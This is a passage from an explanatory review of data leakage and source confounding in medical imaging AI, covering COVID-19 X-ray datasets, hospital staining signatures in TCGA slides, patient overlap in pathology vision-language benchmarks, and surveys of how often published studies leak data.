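| BIMCV / BIMCV | COVIDx / COVIDx | 0.57–0.72 | 0.58–0.82 |
| BIMCV / COVIDx | BIMCV / COVIDx | 0.98–1.00 | 0.94–0.98 |
| BIMCV / COVIDx | COVIDx / BIMCV | 0.42–0.80 | 0.30–0.44 |
| COVIDx / BIMCV | COVIDx / BIMCV | 0.84–0.94 | 0.98–1.00 |
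| COVIDx / BIMCV | BIMCV / COVIDx | 0.04–0.08 | 0.10–0.32 |

Networks trained on COVIDx positives and BIMCV negatives detected at most 8% of positive cases when the sources were swapped. For networks trained on the reverse pairing, the reported figures imply false alarms for about 95% or more of the negative test images, which came from BIMCV, the source of every positive image in training. Both results are much worse than chance, whereas an ordinary loss of accuracy at a new hospital would move scores towards chance.

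Networks trained on BIMCV alone had modest scores that changed much less on new data. Their sensitivity was too low for screening, but the internal test estimated it fairly accurately.

Even with everything outside the lungs hidden, networks trained on COVIDx had a precision of 0.95 to 0.98 on its own test set, but 0.61 to 0.63 on BIMCV. Dhont and colleagues conclude that the sources merged in COVIDx differ in overall properties such as contrast and noise, even though the team had resized all images and evened out their brightness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this explanation, reporting that differences in sharpness and contrast could separate the positive and negative images in COVIDx, but not those in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

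### Adult controls and children with pneumonia

Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, deliberately built a flawed dataset to test the effect of an extreme mismatch. All 8,851 normal X-rays were of adults and came from a public pneumonia challenge, while all 3,883 pneumonia X-rays were of children and came from the Kermany dataset.

Their network reached an F1 score of 98.7% on a test set drawn from the merged data. The team then ran it on 1,349 normal X-rays of children, also from the Kermany dataset. It classified only 3.86% of them correctly, or about 52 images, and the rest were false alarms. A map of the pixels that influenced the network on one of these images mainly highlighted anatomy and body position, which differ between children and adults.

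Maleki and colleagues call the problem a batch effect, a term for technical differences between groups of samples processed separately. The sources in their dataset differ in patient age, hospital and equipment, so the experiment cannot show which difference the network used. The new test images were all normal, so the experiment also cannot show how well the network would detect pneumonia in adults. The internal test did not reveal either problem, because it contained no healthy children and no adults with pneumonia.

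Researchers in other fields knew of this risk before the pandemic. *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* (Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi, 2014) examines how cross-validation can misjudge classifiers on merged biological datasets that differ in both technical conditions and mix of cases.

### Hospital signatures in cancer slides

Source confounding is usually weaker but harder to see when a dataset draws on many hospitals and each supplies both classes. The Cancer Genome Atlas contains slides from more than 140 institutions. Laboratories differ in how they preserve and stain tissue and in the scanners they use. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) found in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that these differences leave a recognisable signature.

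Their networks identified the hospital that supplied a slide with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer type. Standard methods for evening out the stain colours reduced the average only modestly, and it stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. Networks can also pick up these signatures without training on medical images. According to *Biased data, biased AI*, features from a network pretrained on non-medical objects identified the hospital with 70% accuracy.

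The signature matters because hospitals also differ in their patients. In the breast cancer slides, for example, ancestry, tumour subtype and survival varied between hospitals. Howard and colleagues therefore compared ordinary three-fold cross-validation with "preserved-site" cross-validation, which keeps all slides from a hospital in the same fold.

Assigning whole hospitals at random could leave one fold with nearly all the cases of a rare mutation. The team instead used quadratic programming, a method for minimising a sum of squares under constraints, to find an assignment with similar class proportions in every fold. One way to write the objective is

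$$\min_{z}\ \sum_{f=1}^{k}\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{s} n_{sc}\,z_{sf}-\frac{N_c}{k}\right)^{2},\qquad \sum_{f} z_{sf}=1,$$

where *n*ₛ𝒸 is the number of patients of class *c* at hospital *s*, *N*𝒸 is the total for that class, *k* is the number of folds, and *z*ₛ𝒻 is 1 if hospital *s* goes to fold *f* and 0 otherwise. The bracket measures how far a fold's class count is from an equal share, and the constraint puts each hospital in exactly one fold.

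Keeping each hospital's data in a single fold lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.069 across 58 features of the patients and tumours. Of the 56 features that networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 51 had lower scores with this split and 20 could no longer be predicted.

| Cancer and feature | AUROC, hospitals mixed across folds | AUROC, hospitals kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, patient's ancestry | 0.798 | 0.507 |
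| Colorectal cancer, patient's ancestry | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Colorectal cancer, mucus-producing type | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| Squamous lung cancer, three years without progression | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Head and neck cancer, *RHOA* mutation | 0.733 | 0.470 |

Scores mostly held steady for features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade. This fits the explanation that networks rely on the hospital's signature when the tissue gives little information. However, some of the mutations were rare, so chance could account for part of the drop in their scores.

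The errors at one hospital give more direct evidence. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides with a majority of patients of African ancestry. Networks tested on its slides wrongly predicted African ancestry more often when their training data included other slides from that hospital. They had apparently linked the hospital's signature with the ancestry of most of its patients.

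### The remedies and their costs

Researchers can give each source the same proportion of diseased cases so that the source doesn't help predict the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues tested this with five samples, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Pneumonia affected 5% of every sample, and only its distribution between the hospitals changed. The third column below applies the earlier formula to these proportions.

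| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Network, joint test set | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals were balanced, the joint test score was almost the same as the Indiana score. With the largest imbalance in favour of Mount Sinai, the joint test score was 26 points higher than the Indiana score. The Indiana scores also suggest that imbalance produces worse networks, but this is less certain because their confidence intervals overlap.

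Balancing can discard a large part of the data. In the two-hospital example, a dataset with equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients from each hospital could include only 50 patients per group, or 200 of the original 2,000. If a source has no healthy patients, as with the Valencian COVID-19 images in Dataset II, no selection can balance it. Balancing by hospital also leaves differences between departments or scanners within a hospital, unless researchers know about them and balance for them too.

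Holding out whole hospitals discards no data but requires enough hospitals with both classes. If each class comes from its own source, removing one source leaves only one class to train on. Even with the Atlas, Howard and colleagues obtained perfectly matched class proportions for only 32 of the 58 features. For one genetic feature of colorectal cancer, a single fold held more than three quarters of the patients with known results, because one organisation had supplied most of them. The method is also too strict for a model that will only serve the hospitals in its training set.

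An external test set contains no images from the development hospitals. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* recommends testing on new batches rather than merging several batches and splitting them. Suitable data can be hard to find, especially for rare cancers, and a small test set gives an imprecise estimate of performance. For example, the network trained on data from both hospitals had a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885 on the Indiana data.

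A model can score well on external data without relying on signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If COVID-19 is more common in men in both datasets, for instance, recognising sex can improve a network's score on both. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in Datasets I and II, so even the external scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may be too high as measures of how well the networks detected the disease.

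### Real differences between hospitals

A lower score at a held-out hospital can also reflect differences in patients and labeling. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai X-rays were also labeled as showing pneumonia when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effects of such differences from the networks' use of hospital-specific clues.

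A model helps a hospital's staff only if it separates sick patients from healthy ones at that hospital, which the AUROC within each hospital measures and the joint AUROC does not. The hospital is arguably legitimate information, since patients at Mount Sinai were more likely to have a pneumonia label and a doctor would take the local frequency of a disease into account. But the staff already know which hospital they are in.

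Zech and colleagues trained some networks at a single hospital. Comparing these networks on the same test images gives a rough idea of how much of a drop in performance comes from the patients.

| Test images | Network trained at NIH | Network trained at Mount Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 |

The Mount Sinai network scored 8.5 points lower on NIH images than on Mount Sinai images. But the network trained at NIH did only 3.3 points better than it on the NIH images, so much of the drop may come from harder cases or less reliable labels at NIH. The NIH network scored 5.5 points lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH, and the local network beat it there by 10.7 points. Easier images at Mount Sinai may have hidden part of the effect of changing hospitals. The NIH data had less than a tenth as many pneumonia cases, which probably held back the network trained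 on them, so these comparisons can't show exactly how much each factor contributed.

Keeping training and test hospitals separate can also hide a real association between tissue and outcome. Howard and colleagues warn that if the association is present at only one hospital, a network tested there will have had no chance to learn it. To check whether staining alone could make slides identifiable, they artificially altered the stain on some slides from a single hospital. A network identified the altered slides perfectly, and its AUROC was still at least 0.934 after the team corrected the colours. They conclude that networks recognise hospitals so well more because of technical differences than because of differences between patients. It remains unclear how much of the drop in performance for a particular feature is due to staining, because patients also differ between hospitals.

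## Benchmark cases in the training data of pretrained models

A benchmark can include patients from a model's training data even if every dataset involved has a sound split. This happens when one team trains a model on a large public archive and another team draws its test patients from the same archive.

The best-documented examples are in pathology, where most public whole-slide images with matching reports come from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). Researchers use these pairs to build vision-language models, which generate text answers to questions about an image. *WSI-LLaVA* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) started from 10,756 TCGA slides and put 9,642 of them in the training set of its WSI-Bench dataset. If another team drew test slides at random from the same 10,756, about 90% of them would be in that training set.

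*SlideChat* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also used TCGA, with 4,181 slides for training and 734 for a benchmark called SlideBench. When one report covered several slides, all of those slides went into the training set. A later audit found none of the SlideBench test patients in SlideChat's training data, so the split is sound for SlideChat, though not for a model trained on WSI-Bench.

### Matching patients by barcode

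That audit, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, appeared in July 2026 and compared eight training collections with four benchmarks built from TCGA. Every TCGA slide has a barcode such as TCGA-BH-A0BS-01Z-00-DX1, in which BH stands for the institution that supplied the tissue, A0BS for the patient and DX1 for the slide. The researchers matched these codes and calculated

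$$\rho_{\text{case}}=\frac{|C_{\text{test}}\cap C_{\text{train}}|}{|C_{\text{test}}|},$$

the share of a benchmark's patients who also appear in a training collection. The table shows this share for three of the collections.

| Training collection | SlideBench questions | SlideBench captions | WSI-VQA test set | WSI-Bench test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-Bench | 92.3% | 90.2% | 100% | 83.1% |
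| PathGen-1.6M | 94.3% | 94.1% | 90.7% | 70.8% |
| SlideInstruction+ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are minimums because the method misses any slide that has lost its barcode. Another collection, SlideInstruction++, shares no patients with the SlideBench questions but does share 85.5% of the institutions, so a model could still benefit from recognising a hospital's staining.

The 83.1% for WSI-Bench's own split is hard to explain. The collection has 9,850 slides from 8,368 patients, so at most 2,964 slides (30%) can come from patients with more than one slide. If Liang and colleagues had assigned slides at random, no more than about 30% of the test slides would share a patient with a training slide. Either the test slides come mostly from patients with several slides, or the released files differ from the published description.

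### Known patients in "zero-shot" tests

Researchers call a test zero-shot when the model has not trained on examples from that dataset or task. *MLLM-HWSI* (Alawode, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on WSI-Bench, listed WSI-VQA among its zero-shot tests and described it as external. Yet every patient in the WSI-VQA test set is also in the WSI-Bench training set. The wording of the questions may have been new, but the model had already trained on text from the same patients' reports. The other dataset it called external, BCNB, is a set of breast biopsies that does come from outside TCGA.

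According to the audit, five models published after SlideChat used WSI-VQA in this way, but it names only four. Its scores for two of them come from Alawode and colleagues' comparison table, so the developers of those two may not have made the claim themselves.

Chen and colleagues were more careful. Because about 80% of the WSI-VQA test patients appear in SlideChat's unfiltered data, they tested the model on a subset of questions that, they say, "were not in the training set". SlideChat scored 60.2%. They do not say whether they filtered by question, slide or patient, or give the score before filtering, so the effect of the filter is unknown. Alawode and colleagues list almost the same score for SlideChat, 60.1%, beside 69.2% for their own model. If they copied it, they are comparing a score on filtered questions with one on unfiltered questions.

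### Overlap and scores across models

According to the audit, the highest published scores occur on benchmarks with heavy overlap. The accuracies below come from Alawode and colleagues' table, and the overlap figures come from the audit.

| Model | SlideBench TCGA patients in training | Accuracy, SlideBench TCGA | Accuracy, BCNB |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathGen-LLaVA | 94.3% | 46.5% | 40.1% |
| SlideChat | 0% | 81.6% | 54.1% |
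| WSI-LLaVA | 92.3% | 82.5% | 55.3% |
| MLLM-HWSI | 92.3% | 89.6% | 68.7% |

Overlap is only weakly associated with higher scores. PathGen-LLaVA has the most overlap and the lowest score, while SlideChat reaches 81.6% with none. MLLM-HWSI leads SlideChat by 8.0 points on the TCGA questions, where overlap could help it, but by 14.6 points on BCNB, where neither model was trained on data from the test patients. Overlap may still have helped the other models offset an advantage that SlideChat gained by training on questions that Chen and colleagues had generated in the same way as the test questions.

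SlideChat's drop from 81.6% to 54.1% on BCNB can't come from patient overlap. BCNB's questions cover different things, such as hormone receptors, and its slides come from other laboratories. Comparing scores across benchmarks therefore can't separate the effect of leakage from differences in difficulty. The same problem affects models for ordinary photographs, where *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) warns that models trained on different datasets can have different leakage rates.

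A benchmark drawn from the same archive as the training data can fail to reveal a model's weakness, even when the two share no patients. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of SlideChat that combines information across a slide, accuracy stayed at 81.2% on questions from TCGA, the training archive, but fell from 54.1% to 45.5% on BCNB, a separate dataset.

Models may also score highly from the text of the questions alone. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, a follow-up by the audit's team, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the questions without any slides. It answered 52% of the SlideBench questions correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing, and 67% of those in WSI-Bench. They also found that 38% of WSI-Bench's test questions appear in its training set. MLLM-HWSI's reported 97.9% on WSI-Bench is therefore weak evidence that it can interpret slides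 from new patients.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 17 models about cancer in lymph nodes, using 129 slides. Most models did about as well with a blank image as with the whole slide. A model that doesn't use the slide can't recognise a patient from it, so any benefit from overlap with the training data would have to come from the text, such as a familiar question or a detail that also appeared in the patient's report.

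### Leaked and clean patients within one benchmark

Comparing two groups of patients within one benchmark removes some of these differences. The audit ran WSI-LLaVA on SlideBench's TCGA questions and separated patients who were in the model's training data ("leaked") from those who were not ("clean").

| Subset | Leaked patients | Clean patients | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy questions | 71.8% (*n* = 78) | 64.3% (*n* = 14) | 7.5 |
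| Endometrial cancer | 67.4% (*n* = 190) | 61.1% (*n* = 36) | 6.3 |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9% (*n* = 325) | 62.1% (*n* = 58) | 3.8 |
| Diagnosis questions | 64.8% (*n* = 233) | 61.4% (*n* = 44) | 3.4 |

Accuracy was 3 to 8 points higher for leaked patients in every row. If leakage caused the entire 3.8-point gap, it would raise the score on a benchmark with 92.3% overlap by about 3.5 points (0.923 × 3.8).

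But the clean groups are very small. One more correct answer among the 14 in the clean microscopy group would cut that gap from 7.5 points to 0.4. For the two cancers together, a rough 95% interval runs from −10 to +17 points, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a large one.

The four "independent" subsets overlap, though the audit relies on the direction being the same in all of them. The 14 clean microscopy answers and 44 clean diagnosis answers add up to 58, the clean total for the two cancers, and the numbers of correct answers also match (9 + 27 = 36). The table therefore seems to split mostly the same 383 answers in two ways. Subtracting the endometrial row from the combined row leaves colon cancer, where accuracy was 63.7% for leaked patients and 63.6% for clean ones.

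Patients were also not randomly assigned to the two groups. Liang and colleagues excluded cases with more than one report for a slide, so some patients may be in the clean group because their records were ambiguous, which could also make their questions harder. SlideChat could serve as a control because it was trained on neither group. If it also scores higher on the leaked patients, their questions are probably easier. The audit does not report this comparison.

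It is also unclear which version of SlideBench the researchers used. They count 1,292 slides, whereas Chen and colleagues describe 734 and do not list endometrial cancer among their sources. A later, larger release would explain both differences.

### Patient and hospital information in slide features

A model can benefit from overlap through the image only if it can link a test slide to something it saw in training. The audit tested whether this is possible with two encoders, CONCH and TITAN. Developers usually leave the encoder unchanged while they train the language part, so any information about the patient in its features remains available. The researchers compared the features of 6,756 slides by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions.

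| Measure | CONCH | TITAN |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, different institutions | 0.664 | 0.233 |
| Similarity, same institution but different patients | 0.847 | 0.739 |
| Similarity, same patient | 0.936 | 0.902 |
| Slides matched to the right patient | 14.0% | 20.3% |
| AUROC for identifying the institution | 0.955 | 0.980 |

A simple classifier matched slides to patients, choosing among roughly 320 people, so random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time. Much of the extra similarity between slides of the same patient comes from the institution. For both encoders, slides from different patients at the same institution show at least two thirds of it.

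The audit calls this detectable memorisation, which overstates the finding. Two slides of one tumour look alike, so an encoder would probably give them similar features even if it had never trained on that patient. The check shows that a vision-language model could recognise a patient or institution from these features, but it does not test whether any model does.

### Images without reports or answers

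The overlap in the audit involves slides paired with reports or answers, so a model can learn the text that goes with a particular patient's slides. Encoders are trained at an earlier stage, often on images alone. An encoder trained this way may represent the test patients' tissue unusually well, but it has no diagnoses to memorise. The audit does not cover encoder training because developers often do not disclose the images they used.

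Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, provide some evidence on it. For each tile in a collection of oesophageal tissue, they measured the distance in an encoder's features to two groups of tiles:

- the nearest tiles of a different tissue type from the same hospital
- the nearest tiles of the same tissue type from other hospitals

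The ratio of the first distance to the second is high when tissue type matters more than hospital. If exposure to TCGA images helps, the ratio should rise more on TCGA tiles for encoders trained on TCGA.

The median increase was 1.36-fold for nine encoders known to have trained on TCGA and 1.26-fold for the other eleven. The increase was 1.21-fold for an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, so most of the increase probably comes from easier tiles. The exception was Midnight-12k, which trained only on TCGA and whose ratio rose 2.5-fold, from about 4 to about 10. Phikon also trained only on TCGA, but its ratio rose just 1.35-fold, so exposure alone does not explain Midnight-12k's result. Some of the other eleven encoders may have trained on undisclosed TCGA images, which would hide part of the effect. The experiment measured features, so it does not show how much unlabelled exposure raises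 diagnostic accuracy.

### Radiology

Some radiology teams remove the overlap before training. *GLINT* (2026) describes a model trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large chest X-ray archive, and tested on MS-CXR, which is built from the same archive. Its developers excluded the MS-CXR test images from training. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) describes a similar precaution for training without labels. Neither paper measures how much the score would have risen if the overlap had been left in, and there seems to be no such measurement for retinal models.

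Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, looked for signs of exposure in open models. They compared the test images in SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, with 1.85 million figures from biomedical papers, a common source of training data. One encoder flagged 19.8% of the images as having an extremely close match, and a stricter one flagged 4.2%. The researchers inspected all 20 flagged images and found that 19 matched a different patient in the same view and at most one was a copy.

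Four models assigned about the same probability to the correct answers whether or not the image had a close match. The differences were small, went in both directions and were no clearer than those for BLIP-2, a general model with no known training on medical questions. This suggests that similar images of other patients give little advantage, but it does not show what happens when the same patient is in the training data.

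Xu and colleagues also tested whether models had been trained on the question files. A model that has never trained on a file should give the released order of its questions no higher probability than a random shuffle. For a public copy of OmniMedVQA, another medical question set, all five models tested gave the released order a higher probability than nearly all of 10,000 shuffles, while BLIP-2 did not. The copy contains only a training set, so training on it may have been legitimate.

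A single unexposed model is a weak control for this test. On PathVQA, a pathology question set, BLIP-2 also favoured the released order, but a second general model, InstructBLIP, did not. Xu and colleagues concluded that the order of the questions had caused a false alarm. If InstructBLIP had been their only control, they could have mistaken this false alarm for exposure. For OmniMedVQA, they report only one control, BLIP-2, and do not estimate how much any exposure raised accuracy.

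Release dates offer stronger assurance than these statistical tests. An updated version of *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) includes TAIX Ray, a collection of 215,385 frontal chest X-rays released in February 2026, after every model in the comparison was built. Later models could have trained on it.

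## How common leakage is in published studies

Most estimates of how often leakage occurs come from reviews of the methods sections of published papers. A paper may describe a split that keeps each patient's images in the same set, describe one that doesn't, or give too little detail to tell. Missing detail doesn't prove leakage, so the counts below separate confirmed leakage from unclear reporting where the reviews allow it.

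### Alzheimer's disease

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* surveyed 32 studies. Six of them (19%) had clear leakage, and another ten (31%) explained too little for the reviewers to judge. The survey's figure of about 50% that "could report biased results" combines both groups, so the share with leakage could be anywhere from 19% to 50%. The six exclude an experiment that deliberately leaked data to measure the effect.

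In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 studies selected from 2,368 records and sorted the studies into three levels of risk.

| Risk of leakage | Main criteria | Studies | Accuracy | Mean accuracy | Tested on external data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | confirmed patient-level split, clearly described validation | 27 (61%) | 66–90% | 78.5% | 5 |
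| Moderate | ambiguous or incomplete description | 11 (25%) | 85–96% | 91.3% | 2 |
| High | split by slice or brain region, no held-out data, or several serious flaws | 6 (14%) | 95–99% | 97.1% | 0 |

If every study with an ambiguous description also had leakage, the share would rise from 14% to 39%. The high-risk group includes one study that was placed there because it had no held-out test set, so the group's size is not a count of studies with patient overlap. Young and colleagues developed the three risk levels themselves and acknowledge that nobody has validated them and that some ratings were subjective. Only 22.7% of the studies shared their code, so the ratings are based on what the papers report, and the team warns that leakage may be more common than it could detect.

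The review also reports that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. However, only three of the 44 studies date from 2016–2019, so the first figure is two studies out of three, while the second is two out of 21. Of the other 20 studies, all but one of which appeared in 2020 or 2021, two (10%) were high-risk. The review therefore shows no decline after 2019, and the earlier drop depends on three papers. The reported rise in patient-level splits, from 33.3% to 71.4%, depends on the same three papers, one of which used such a split.

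### COVID-19

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) reviews papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described new models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT. The reviewers found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after an initial screening and 61 after a quality check. They concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biases or both.

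That conclusion covers many faults besides leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan, who keep a running list of reviews that found leakage in machine-learning research, count 16 affected papers out of 62 in this review, or 26%. Their total is one higher than the one given above, probably because they used a later version of the review. The faults they list are missing test sets, duplicates in both training and test data, and unrepresentative test data. Some of the 16 papers may therefore have chosen data poorly, for example with source confounding, rather than put images of the same patient in both the training and test sets.

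The quality check had already removed 354 of the 415 studies (85%), so the 26% figure covers only the studies that passed. The rejected studies may well have been worse.

### A tally across fields

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists 22 papers from 17 fields that documented leakage, in a total of 294 studies. Kapoor and Narayanan have since extended the list online, and the version updated in May 2024 has 41 papers from 30 fields and 648 affected studies. Almost a quarter of those studies (156) come from a single review in law.

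These totals do not give a rate. Kapoor and Narayanan present their survey as a lower bound, not a systematic sample, because fields use different words for the same errors and a complete search was impractical. The survey lists only reviews that found errors, so it would leave out a review that looked for leakage and found none. On the other hand, most of the reviewers read only the papers, so they would have missed any error that shows up only in the code.

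Twenty of the 41 entries give the number of studies reviewed, and in these the share affected ranges from 15% to 100%. The share varies widely even within medical imaging. One neuroimaging review found problems in 18 of 122 studies (15%), the COVID-19 review in 16 of 62 (26%), and another radiology review in 39 of 50 (78%). The neuroimaging review counts only dependence between training and test samples, which includes patient overlap. The review that found 78% also counts missing test sets, preprocessing or feature selection on the whole dataset, inputs the model should not have had, and biased sampling.

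### Surgical video, dental X-rays and brain scans

Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, examined papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. Of the conference's 730 papers, 46 applied deep learning to surgical data, mostly video. Two people screened each paper, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The team also consulted 92 experts about common mistakes, but its leakage figures refer to the papers.

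The screeners assessed 45 papers for potential sources of leakage. They found none in 12 (26.7%) and marked eight (17.8%) as unclear. The published percentages add up to more than 100% because a paper could have several faults. Even if the faults overlapped as much as possible, at least 22 papers (49%) had a specific potential source of leakage, though this does not confirm that leakage occurred. The faults included dependence between training and test samples in nine papers and a missing test set in eight.

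One person later screened 89 papers from the 2025 conference with a simpler protocol. Of these, 22% explicitly reported an untouched test set, down from 47% in 2023, and 74% were unclear about it, up from 37%. Reporting may have worsened, but a single reader may also have been quicker to record "unclear" than a team that discussed each disagreement.

For *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, Hashim, Gismalla and colleagues (2026) searched seven databases and several other sources for models that assess bone loss around the teeth. Only four of the 16 publications they included explicitly confirmed that no patient appeared in more than one part of the data. The other 12 either split the data by image or did not state whether they split by image or by patient. The review does not report how many did each, so the 12 cannot all be counted as having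 leakage.

Leakage is a real risk in these 12, though, because a full series of X-rays of one mouth has 14 to 20 images, so an image-level split would put images of nearly every test patient in the training set too.

Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*. They reviewed 91 studies from 2025 that applied machine learning to MRI or CT in areas relevant to neurosurgery, such as brain tumours, strokes and spinal disease. They rated the risk of leakage as low in 85 studies (93.4%), a rating that required clear separation of the training, validation and test sets by patient or hospital. Two studies had a moderate risk, three were unclear, and one fell into a mixed category of high or unclear risk. The ratings again come from published descriptions, which Sulaimanov and colleagues warn may not reveal subtler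 leaks, such as preprocessing the whole dataset before splitting it.

### Why the estimates disagree

The table compares the reviews, using Kapoor and Narayanan's count for COVID-19.

| Review | Studies judged | Leakage found or likely | Unclear | No leakage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* | 32 | 6 (19%) | 10 (31%) | 16 (50%) |
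| Young and colleagues, Alzheimer's disease | 44 | 6 (14%) | 11 (25%) | 27 (61%) |
| *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* | 62 | 16 (26%) | not counted | not counted |
| Reinke and colleagues, surgery | 45 | at least 22 (49%), potential sources only | up to 11 (24%) | 12 (27%) |
| Hashim and colleagues, dental X-rays | 16 | not counted separately | 12 (75%), including any that split by image | 4 (25%) |
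| Sulaimanov and colleagues, neuroimaging | 91 | at most 1 (1%) | 5 or 6 (5–7%) | 85 (93%) |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the reviewers chose their studies. Sulaimanov and colleagues searched only PubMed and required each record to match at least one of the terms "bias", "external validation", "generalizability", "reproducibility" and "data leakage". Researchers who use these terms are more likely to have thought about how to split their data. The search also raised the share of studies that reported external validation, which was 75.8% of the 91 studies, compared with 15.9% in Young and colleagues' review. The 93.4% figure is therefore a fair description of clinically oriented papers that discuss validation, but not of medical imaging research as a whole.

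Other reviews filtered their studies too. Young and colleagues excluded papers with too little detail to assess how the researchers had handled the data, which removed some papers they would otherwise have rated as unclear. Reinke and colleagues took every eligible paper from one conference, whether or not it described its split well, and found far more problems. Computer scientists and clinicians also write for different venues, so actual practice may differ between a technical conference and the journals in PubMed.

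The risk of leakage also depends on the kind of data. Only nine of Sulaimanov and colleagues' 91 studies relied on public datasets, while 60 used data from several centres. A team that collects scans from hospitals can usually identify each scan's patient and hold out an entire hospital, but someone who downloads a merged collection of loose slices may be unable to do either. Papers that use the same public dataset can also repeat the same mistake. In *Breast Cancer Detection Using Infrared Thermography*, Ryan and Agaian (2025) surveyed 26 studies of breast heat images, 20 of which used the same public dataset. They warn that some reported results may be unreliable because researchers may have split one patient's images between training and test sets.

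All the counts of leakage are too low because reviewers cannot detect faults in a dataset by reading a study's methods section. For example, more than a quarter of the test images in the official split of the Nickparvar brain tumour dataset have a near-duplicate in the training folder. A study that used this split could describe its method accurately and completely, and a reviewer would probably rate it as sound.

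The reviews also cover different years, so some of the difference between their findings could reflect better practice in newer work. None of them shows this convincingly, because the neuroimaging review covers a single year, the trend in the Alzheimer's review starts from only three papers, and the two surgical screenings suggest the opposite.

### Comparing the scores of leaky and sound papers

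In their review, Young and colleagues found that mean accuracy was 18.6 points higher in the high-risk studies than in the low-risk studies. They conclude that leakage is the most powerful source of inflated results in this field. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but its size does not measure the effect of leakage, because the two groups of studies differ in more than how they split their data.

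Comparing scores from leaky and sound papers can exaggerate or hide the effect of leakage if the two groups study tasks of different difficulty. Suppose leakage adds ten points to any score, and a sound study would report 88% on an easy task and 78% on a harder one. If most leaky papers study the easy task and most sound papers the harder one, a typical leaky paper will report 98% and a typical sound paper 78%. The gap is 20 points, twice the effect of leakage. If the tasks were swapped, typical papers in both groups would report 88%, and leakage would seem to have no effect.

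Such differences between studies are common. In the Alzheimer's review, studies of MRI alone had a mean accuracy of 84.2%, while the four that used recordings of the brain's electrical activity averaged 91.3%. Across the dental studies, accuracy depended more on how the researchers defined bone loss than on how advanced their network was. Studies that counted any detectable loss scored higher than those that counted only loss severe enough to matter clinically.

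The ratings may widen the gap. A reviewer who sees 99% accuracy has reason to look harder for a flaw, and the score may influence their judgement where a paper is vague.

The low-risk range of 66–90% can't be taken as the true accuracy of these models either, although Young and colleagues treat it that way in their abstract. Only five of the 27 low-risk studies tested their models on external data. In Rumala's Alzheimer's experiment, even a patient-level split gave an accuracy 25 points higher than the accuracy on new people.

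Only an experiment that runs the same method on the same data with both a leaky and a clean split can isolate the inflation, as in the comparisons across imaging types described earlier. The most direct evidence Young and colleagues cite is one of these comparisons, in which Yagis and colleagues found a fall from 94% to 66%. Reinke and colleagues also ran a small test in which a network outlined surgical instruments in video frames. Its Dice score was 0.74 when the training and test sets contained frames from the same patients, but 0.55 on unseen data. Such experiments measure the inflation for one dataset and network, so multiplying their results by a prevalence figure would not give the average inflation in the literature.

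### A suspected leak in a breast MRI study

When a paper doesn't clearly explain how it split its data, an outsider can find it hard to find out. In the blog post *reporting concerns on data leakage*, the researcher who raised the concern describes one attempt.

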